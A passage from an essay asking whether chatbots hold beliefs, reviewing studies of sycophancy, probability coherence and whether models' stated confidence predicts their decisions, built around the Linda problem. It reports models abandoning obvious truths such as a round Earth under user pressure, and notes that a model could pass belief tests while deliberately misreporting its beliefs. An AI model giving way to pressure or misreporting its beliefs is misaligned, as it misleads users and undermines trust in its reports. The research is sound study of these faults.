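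*BASIL* (2025) uses this idea to study sycophancy, the tendency of chatbots to side with their users. It compares the probability a model states after the prompt changes with the probability Bayes' rule would require, given the model's earlier answers. A change in the stated probability is then a fault only if it is larger or smaller than the evidence warrants. The paper does not assume that the stated probabilities correspond to anything inside the model, so its results bear most directly on views that define belief by behaviour.

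Models follow Bayes' rule imperfectly. *Are LLM Belief Updates Consistent with Bayes' Theorem?* tested only models without chat training and found that the larger and more capable ones came closer to it. *From Prompts to Posteriors* (2026) found that models which answered without reasoning first did not update accurately even in a simple setting. In *LLMs are not (consistently) Bayesian*, Chen, Jörke and colleagues (2026) compared several ways for a model to take in evidence. Some led to nearly Bayesian updates, while others seemed to rely on a learned rule of thumb. The rules of thumb often did better on the task than exact Bayesian calculation. Chen and colleagues conclude that the models' probabilities are inaccurate to begin with. A model that departs from Bayes' rule is therefore not always ignoring evidence, since the exact calculation may start from inaccurate probabilities.

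The opposite fault is to change an answer without any new evidence. Sokol and colleagues tested for this with five claims that people would hardly ever give up, including that 2 + 2 = 4, the Earth is not flat, and Madrid is the capital of Spain. They wanted to know whether models have *core beliefs*, meaning commitments on which so much else depends that a believer keeps them even when she can't answer an argument against them. A user began by asserting the opposite of each claim, then pressed the model over 20 turns without offering any evidence specific to that claim. Some messages appealed to friendship and trust, and others argued that a model trained on text doesn't really know anything.

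All eight models from October 2025 gave up the claim, usually within three to eight turns. Their eight successors from February 2026 often resisted the appeals to friendship but were still vulnerable to the sceptical arguments. They typically conceded that their confidence only reflected their training text, then applied that concession to the claim itself. Sokol and colleagues found at least one way to make each model give up the claim. No model kept the claim while admitting that it couldn't answer the argument, which is what many people do when they hear an argument that motion is impossible.

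Sokol and colleagues scored the models strictly, marking a model as having given way at a turn if it accepted the falsehood or suspended judgment in even one of five runs. A model that gave way in one run in ten would have a 41 percent chance of receiving that mark, so the study shows that these models *can* stop affirming an obvious truth, but not how often they do. We also don't know that the models stopped believing anything. After GPT-4o agreed that the Earth was flat, it described a sun that circles overhead like a lamp. It drew the consequences of its new claim quite well, but it might have done the same in writing a fantasy story. Passing the test of implication is therefore weak evidence of belief when a user has just talked the chatbot into the claim.

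Giving way to a challenge should be judged differently in the Linda case, because very little depends on her job and we wouldn't expect a belief about it to be as protected as a core belief. The sketch is also weak evidence for the answer. If the user says "I don't think that's right" and the chatbot replies that the sketch never mentions a job, it has reasonably reconsidered the evidence it already had in response to the objection. If it replies that Linda must be a bank teller because the user seems to think so, it has given way to pressure.

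A control question would help to show whether the chatbot is weighing evidence or seeking the user's approval. The user could object in the same words when the chatbot says that Linda majored in philosophy, which the sketch states. A chatbot that is weighing evidence should keep its answer about her degree but may change its answer about her job. If it gives up both equally easily, its answers depend on the user's approval, and its record in fresh conversations was perfect because nobody had objected.

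### What people could be expected to pass

Defenders of chatbot belief can fairly object that people fail these tests too, as well as violating the conjunction rule, and that if such failures ruled out belief, hardly anyone would believe anything. Zhu and Griffiths note that people give different probabilities for the same event on different occasions without having learned anything new, and that their answers vary most when they are near 50 percent.

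People do worse than GPT-5 on some measures of coherence. Imannezhad and colleagues asked GPT-5 to make a set of political probability judgments that a large group of people had already made. Some of the people made *double* conjunction errors, rating a conjunction as more probable than both of its parts. GPT-5 made only single errors, rating a conjunction as more probable than one of its parts. Its probabilities for a claim and its negation added up to almost exactly 1. If coherence were the measure of belief, GPT-5 would be a better believer than the people in the study, but nobody should conclude that from a questionnaire.

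The objection shows that a single failure doesn't prove that chatbots have no beliefs. But it doesn't show that a chatbot has any particular belief, because we don't excuse people's inconsistency about particular claims either. Suppose a man denies that his brother lives in Leeds and, a moment later, denies that his brother lives anywhere else. We would still think he has beliefs about most things, but we would stop telling others where he thinks his brother lives. We should treat a chatbot the same way if it denies that Linda is a philosopher and also denies that she isn't.

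Errors also differ in whether a belief can explain them. The students' mistake about the bank teller can be explained by something they believed about Linda. Jev went from always right to always wrong when two options changed places, and no belief about the person in the question would explain that. People are sensitive to the order of options too, but if someone's answer about Linda reversed completely whenever we swapped two lines on a form, we would doubt that they had an opinion of her.

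The comparison also has to give the person and the chatbot the same chance to remember their earlier answers. A person who answers a question in the morning can recall her answer when she gets a reworded version in the afternoon, but a chatbot can't do this in a new conversation. Testing it across conversations is more like questioning a person whose memory we have wiped in between. *From Prompts to Posteriors* found that models' probabilities often conflicted across separate conversations, but that the stronger models were mostly coherent within one. If the believer is a virtual instance, as seemed most natural for a belief about Linda, the result within one conversation is the relevant one. Testing within one conversation slightly favors the chatbot, because it can match the earlier answers in the text, but a person's memory gives her much the same help.

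A fair standard would therefore test the chatbot mostly within one conversation, and apply Schwitzgebel's conditions for belief\* as leniently as we would to an ordinary person's everyday opinion. The chatbot should give the same answer to nearly all plain rewordings of the question, though it may slip occasionally if it then corrects itself. Its probabilities needn't add up exactly. If the user points out that it has rated "feminist philosopher" as more probable than "philosopher", it should recognise the conflict and change one of the figures, as many people would.

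This standard is quite lenient about errors in arithmetic but much less so about answers that change with rewording. A chatbot that failed only on the conjunction rule would make the same mistake as most of Tversky and Kahneman's undergraduates. But if it called Linda a feminist philosopher whenever it was asked in English and a social worker whenever it was asked in French, we should conclude, as we would about a bilingual person who did the same, that it had a habit of speech in each language but no settled opinion about Linda.

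## Whether the answer predicts what the model decides and does

A settled opinion normally affects what people do as well as what they say. If a man tells everyone that his brother lives in Leeds but posts the birthday card to Cardiff every year, we treat the address on the card as better evidence of what he believes. Most theories of belief include this link between belief and action. For a dispositionalist, acting on a claim is part of the pattern that makes up the belief. Interpretationists attribute beliefs in order to explain actions, and Herrmann and Levinstein count a state as belief-like only if it affects what the model writes.

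Credences have the closest link to decisions. *The Theory of Fallible Probability and The Dynamics of Degrees of Belief* (2008) accepts a definition, which it credits to Frank Ramsey and Bruno de Finetti, among others, that your credence in a claim is the price you consider fair for a bet that pays 1 if the claim is true and nothing otherwise. Someone who thinks 30p is a fair price for a ticket that pays £1 if Linda is a feminist philosopher has a credence of 0.3 in that claim, however confidently they talk about Linda.

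### What acting on the claim would look like

A chatbot acts mostly by writing text, so its words and actions are harder to separate than those of the man with the card. But on some requests, it will do worse if it relies on Linda being a philosopher and she isn't one.

Suppose the user wants a present for Linda and asks the chatbot to choose between a subscription to a philosophy journal and a bookshop voucher. The journal is the better present only if she is a philosopher. A book on feminism would be a poor test, since it would suit a feminist in any job. Or suppose the user asks for an invitation to a dinner where each guest will talk about their work. A chatbot that believed Linda was a philosopher might ask her to speak about her research, while one that had only guessed might leave a gap for the user to fill in. The user could also offer the chatbot a bet on Linda's job at stated odds.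 A chatbot with a search tool could look Linda up before answering. It would have little reason to search if it were sure of her job, but it should search if it were unsure and a mistake would be embarrassing.

If the user makes these requests in the original conversation, the chatbot may choose the journal only to stay consistent with its earlier answer, but making them in a new conversation tests a different instance.

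### One hidden number for each case

In *Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models*, the economist Alex Smolin and the computer scientist Bryan Wilder test whether a model's statements and decisions fit together in this way. They ask whether an observer can assign one hidden number to each case, interpret it as the model's degree of belief, and use it to predict the model's responses. Tests for lying, such as the MASK benchmark, already assume that models have beliefs to lie about.

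Nine models received 500 cases in each of three domains. In the medical domain, the model read a patient's profile from an American health survey, and the unknown was whether the patient had chronic kidney disease. Another domain used transcripts of Werewolf, a party game in which players try to work out who is secretly a werewolf. In the last, the model read descriptions of two conditions in a social science experiment and judged whether the average response would be higher in the first.

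Each case came with 16 prompts, all at temperature 1. Three asked how likely the unknown was: as a number, on a five-point scale, and as a choice among ranges. The other 13 asked for a decision. One was a plain choice, such as whether to screen the patient. The remaining 12 stated the same four decision problems in three ways:

- as a rule, such as "screen if the probability of disease is at least 20 percent";
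- as a bet, such as one that gains 4 points if the patient has the disease and loses 1 point otherwise;
- as a pair of costs, such as a missed case being 4 times as bad as an unnecessary test.

The right decision is the same in these three examples. In general, a bet that gains r points or loses 1 is worth taking when the probability of winning is above 1/(r + 1). The values of r were 2, 4, 9 and 19, which give thresholds of 33.3, 20, 10 and 5 percent.

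The hidden number, z, lies between 0 and 1. For each yes-or-no decision j, the main equation is

logit P(yes to j) = α_j + β_j × logit(z),

where logit(x) = ln(x / (1 − x)) and β_j is positive. The model is therefore more likely to say yes as z rises. The decision is evenly balanced where α_j + β_j × logit(z) = 0, and β_j sets how sharply the model switches from no to yes around that point. If α is 2.77 and β is 2, for example, the switch comes at z = 0.2. The model would then say yes 16 percent of the time at z = 0.1 and 88 percent of the time at z = 0.4. A further equation ties z to the probabilities the model states, so that a z of 0.4 means an average stated probability of 40 percent.

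The equation is deliberately simple. If each decision could depend on z in any way, one number could encode almost any behaviour, and we could learn nothing about belief from a good fit. Smolin and Wilder also tried more flexible curves and a second hidden number, but neither noticeably improved the predictions.

### How well the number predicts

They estimated α and β for each decision from one set of cases. For new cases, they worked out z from the three probability questions and predicted the 13 decisions, then did the reverse. They scored the predictions mainly by *concordance*, which is how often the predictions put two cases in the right order when the model responded differently to them. Guessing scores 0.5 and perfect prediction scores 1.

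The most capable models scored between 0.8 and 0.95, and the hidden number accounted for 60 to 90 percent of the variation in their responses. Weak models scored much lower. Their decisions still tended to move in the right direction as z rose, but only loosely. The strong models came closer to switching cleanly at a threshold.

Smolin and Wilder also ran a harder test, predicting kinds of decision the observer had never seen the model make. They fitted the equation to two of the three framings and predicted the third, did the same with the three domains, and then changed both at once. For the most capable models, the predictions put yes-or-no decisions in the right order almost perfectly and accounted for roughly 60 to 80 percent of the variation. For weaker models, accuracy fell considerably. The results for the most capable models are the paper's best evidence for belief, because a statistical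 summary of someone's past bets wouldn't normally predict how they would vote in Werewolf.

Smolin and Wilder estimate that, for the best models, a single stated probability has over 90 percent of the value of all the responses, measured by how far concordance rises above 0.5. For instance, if all the responses gave a concordance of 0.90 and the stated probability alone gave 0.87, the share would be 0.37/0.40, or 92.5 percent.

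Weaker models were also sensitive to framing. They often needed a higher z to accept a bet than to follow the equivalent rule, so a model might put an event's probability at 60 percent and still turn down a bet on it at 2 to 1. Smolin and Wilder don't call this irrational, since a cautious person might do the same. They suggest that weaker models apply instructions about probabilities unevenly because they have degrees of belief but don't hold them as probabilities. The effect had largely disappeared in the strongest models.

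Every prompt contained the whole profile, so z, like the constant answer about Linda, is better evidence of a disposition to believe than of a stored belief. But that disposition affects what the model decides as well as what it says.

### What changes when the reasoning changes

Smolin and Wilder also tested whether the hidden number belongs to the model or to an instance. They gave Gemma 3 12B and DeepSeek V3.2 30 cases from each domain. For each case, they had each model reason about the unknown five separate times, without asking for a figure. They then continued from each piece of reasoning five times, asking for a probability, which gave 750 answers per model in each domain.

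Answers that followed the same piece of reasoning were more alike than answers that followed different pieces. Typically, about half of the variation in stated probability within a single case came from which piece of reasoning the model had written before answering.

In a larger version with 20 pieces of reasoning per case, they collected all 16 responses after each piece. Answers given after one piece of reasoning helped to predict decisions made after another, so instances of the same model tend to judge a case alike. But answers usually predicted decisions better, sometimes much better, when both followed the same reasoning.

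A user who wants to know what a model will decide should therefore ask the instance that will make the decision. For general purposes, "the model thinks this patient is probably ill" is a fair summary, though it averages over instances that have reached somewhat different views. Half is also only a share of the variation, which may itself be small. If all the answers about a case lay between 10 and 12 percent, half of that variation would make no practical difference. Neither of the two models was among the strongest in the study.

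In the Linda case, one instance might consider how few philosophy graduates stay in philosophy and arrive at a credence of 3 percent, while another might focus on how well the sketch fits an academic and arrive at 40 percent. Both could still answer "feminist philosopher", because no other single job seems more likely to them. A thousand instances could therefore give the same answer but assign it very different probabilities, and we would find out only by offering them bets.

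The branching method also helps with the problem of where to ask. Two continuations of the same reasoning share what the model had worked out about Linda before they split, but neither contains the other's answer. If the model calls her a philosopher in one and chooses the journal in the other, the choice can't simply be copied from the answer.

### Studies that find words and actions apart

Pal, Kitanovski and colleagues (2025) got a much less favourable result in *Knowing What You Know Is Not Enough*. They tested seven models, from Llama 3.1 8B to GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 Pro, and measured confidence in up to three ways: asking for a probability, reading the probabilities of the tokens for "true" and "false", and counting how often repeated samples agreed.

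In the main experiment, each model gave its confidence about 366 questions from the forecasting site Metaculus. It then saw the market's probability for each event and placed a bet. A model that thinks an event is 60 percent likely should bet against it if the market's probability is 70 percent, because a bet on the event is overpriced. The models bet on the side implied by their own confidence at most 79 percent of the time, and the GPT models bet on the opposite side more often than not. They had no trouble with a warm-up question about a fair coin, so they could follow the instructions at least in a simple case.

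Pal and colleagues asked each model to bet under two different goals, and its choices of side under the two had a correlation of around 90 percent. The repeated bets alone would have suggested that the models held firm opinions, but the bets often contradicted the models' stated confidence.

Another experiment gave models a choice similar to whether to look Linda up. The models answered 400 trivia questions, and in a separate conversation they could use a search tool that the prompt described as reliably correct. Pal and colleagues measured whether a model searched less as its confidence rose, on a scale from −1 to +1, without assuming a right level of confidence for searching. Most results were positive but well short of 1, and those for Mistral's stated confidence and Llama's token probabilities were close to zero. Some models declined to search even when they had almost no confidence in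 their own answer.

They also told models that their answers were wrong, to test whether the models defended answers more often when they were more confident in them. On the same scale, with confidence measured by token probabilities, GPT-4o scored 0.84 and Gemini 2.5 Pro only 0.44, about the same as much smaller models. Across all the experiments, how well a model's confidence matched its accuracy was a poor predictor of whether it acted on that confidence.

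Pal and colleagues think two explanations are plausible and may both be partly true. The methods of measuring confidence may miss whatever the models act on, or the models may have no fixed internal confidence to measure.

Yamin, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *When Agents Say One Thing and Do Another*, set out to test reported beliefs without assuming anything about what a model wants. Wilder is one of the authors, and his later study with Smolin builds on the two conditions proposed here:

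- *Sufficiency*: the stated probability should contain everything the model knows about the outcome that affects its decision. If we already know the stated probability, learning the decision shouldn't help us to predict the truth. If it does help, the model knows more than it says.
- *Monotonicity*: as the stated probability rises, the model's choices should shift towards the actions that are better when the claim is true.

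Researchers asked GPT-5 (with high and with minimal reasoning), DeepSeek R1 and Llama 4 Scout about heart disease, diabetes, fever in children, and crying in children. In one conversation the model gave the probability of a condition, and in another it diagnosed the condition, ruled it out, or deferred.

All 16 combinations of model and problem failed the sufficiency test, though most failed only slightly. Adding the decision to the stated probability reduced the error in predicting the patient's true condition by an average of about 5 percent for GPT-5 with high reasoning and for DeepSeek R1, and by 15 percent for Llama. DeepSeek's margin of error included zero improvement. Heart disease had the largest average reduction across the models, at 16 percent. Choices moved clearly in the right direction in nine of the 16 combinations and clearly in the wrong direction in one, Llama on fever.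 The other six were compatible with monotonicity but did not firmly establish it.

Yamin and colleagues also checked whether the models' stated probabilities obeyed the law of total probability. They found large errors, and no model consistently did better than the others. Models that did well on the decision tests didn't necessarily do well on this one. A chatbot could therefore act sensibly on its credence about Linda even if the probabilities it states about her are inconsistent with each other.

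### Whether the findings conflict

The studies would judge the model that gives a probability of 60 percent but refuses a bet at 2 to 1 differently. Pal and colleagues compare each bet with the one that the model's confidence implies, so by their method the refusal is a contradiction. In Smolin and Wilder's main analysis, the refusal shows only that the model has a high threshold for betting, and its decisions remain predictable if it applies that threshold consistently. Yamin and colleagues wouldn't count one refusal against the model either, because they allow any preferences that stay the same from case to case.

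Some of the mismatch in Pal and colleagues' market experiment may come from bad betting rather than unstable belief. A model might bet on whichever outcome it rates as likely and ignore the price. The fair coin couldn't reveal this, since neither side is more likely. If a model's confidence was close to the market price, a small change in its estimate could also put it on the wrong side of the bet. But neither explanation applies to the search experiment, where a model only had to search more when it was less sure.

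Smolin and Wilder also tested none of the same models as Pal and colleagues, and their strongest, such as GPT-5.6 Terra, are more than a year newer than GPT-4o. They found that coherence rises with capability, and their weak models have some of the faults that Pal and colleagues describe. But Pal and colleagues found that Gemini 2.5 Pro was sometimes less consistent than much smaller models, so the findings about the trend still conflict. Running the market experiment on the newest models would help to resolve this.

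Other results suggest that the type of decision matters. Wang, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Are LLM Decisions Faithful to Verbal Confidence?*, varied the penalty for a wrong answer and let models abstain. The models' stated confidence was often informative, but they kept answering even when high penalties made this a poor choice. By contrast, *Do Large Language Models Know What They Are Capable Of?* (2025) found that models deciding whether to take on contracts acted approximately rationally, given the chances of success they reported. Companies may well have trained models so thoroughly to answer questions that they answer whatever their confidence, and decisions about contracts may not trigger that habit. The Linda question is a request for an answer, and stated confidence seems to have the least influence on how models respond to such requests.

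A model may also pursue something other than the goal in the prompt. *Diagnosing and Improving Probabilistic Reasoning in Large Language Models* (2026) describes another study by Yamin and colleagues, which found that models tend to fall back on their own preferences instead of adopting the ones a user specifies. If a chatbot refused a favorable bet that Linda is a feminist philosopher, it might doubt that she is one, or its training might have made it wary of gambling. We would need to see it make several kinds of decisions to tell which.

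### A version of the experiment for Linda

To apply Smolin and Wilder's method to Linda, an experimenter would need sketches of many other people too. One sketch gives only one hidden number, so the experimenter couldn't see whether the chatbot's decisions change as that number does. The experimenter could write 500 sketches, under new names, that vary the person's degree, politics and later career, with some pointing strongly to philosophy and others away from it.

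For each sketch, she would ask the 16 questions in fresh conversations, with "this person is a feminist philosopher" as the unknown. The plain decision could be the choice between the journal and the voucher. The invitation would be harder to use, because someone would have to judge whether each draft treated the guest as a philosopher.

Smolin and Wilder's four bets would need some additions. The most demanding of them requires a credence of only 33.3 percent, so it can't distinguish a mild opinion from a firm one. The last two rows here are extra bets that can:

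| Gain if Linda is a feminist philosopher | Loss if she isn't | Credence needed | Chatbot at 4% | Chatbot at 60% | Chatbot at 97% |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 19 | 1 | 5% | Declines | Accepts | Accepts |
| 9 | 1 | 10% | Declines | Accepts | Accepts |
| 4 | 1 | 20% | Declines | Accepts | Accepts |
| 2 | 1 | 33.3% | Declines | Accepts | Accepts |
| 1 | 3 | 75% | Declines | Declines | Accepts |
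| 1 | 19 | 95% | Declines | Declines | Accepts |

All three chatbots could give the same answer to the original question every time, but only the one at 97 percent has a belief anywhere near as firm as the belief that Paris is in France.

The experimenter should ask for the probability in a conversation where the chatbot hasn't yet named a job. Kumaran (2026) argues for the claim in the paper's title, *Reported Confidence in LLMs Tracks Commitment More Than Correctness*. If that claim is right, a probability given after the chatbot names a job may reflect how committed it is to that answer.

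She could then add the original question, "What is she?", as a seventeenth prompt and estimate α and β for it. What she could infer from the chatbot's constant answer about Linda would depend on its answers about other people. If it called nearly everyone in the sketches a feminist philosopher, β would be close to zero, and she could infer nothing about its credence from the answer. If it gave the answer whenever z was above 0.03, the answer would be a guess. If it gave the answer only when z was above 0.9, always giving it about Linda would be good evidence of a high credence, because a credence near the threshold would produce a mixture of answers.

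Yamin and colleagues' sufficiency test would not work here, because it compares decisions with the truth, and there is no truth about an invented woman's job. The experimenter could instead base the sketches on real people whose jobs she knew, with their permission and under other names. That would also make the bets more sensible, since the chatbot could reasonably object that nobody can settle a bet about Linda. The test also needs decisions that vary. A chatbot that chose the journal for everyone would pass trivially, because its choice would carry no information about anyone.

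Even a perfect result would not settle the philosophical dispute, as the researchers admit. Smolin and Wilder write that a sceptic could accept all their findings and still deny that models have beliefs. They measure how useful it is to describe a model as having beliefs, which would largely satisfy an interpretationist. But z is a number in the observer's equation, and they take no position on whether belief also requires a particular internal state. Yamin and colleagues say that passing their tests is closer to failing to disprove a reported belief than to proving it, and that a sufficiently sophisticated model could pass while deliberately misreporting its beliefs.

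Both studies also deal only with single decisions about a claim that is either true or false. Smolin and Wilder leave longer tasks to future work, so their method would suit the bet and the birthday present better than a task like organising a conference where Linda is supposed to speak.
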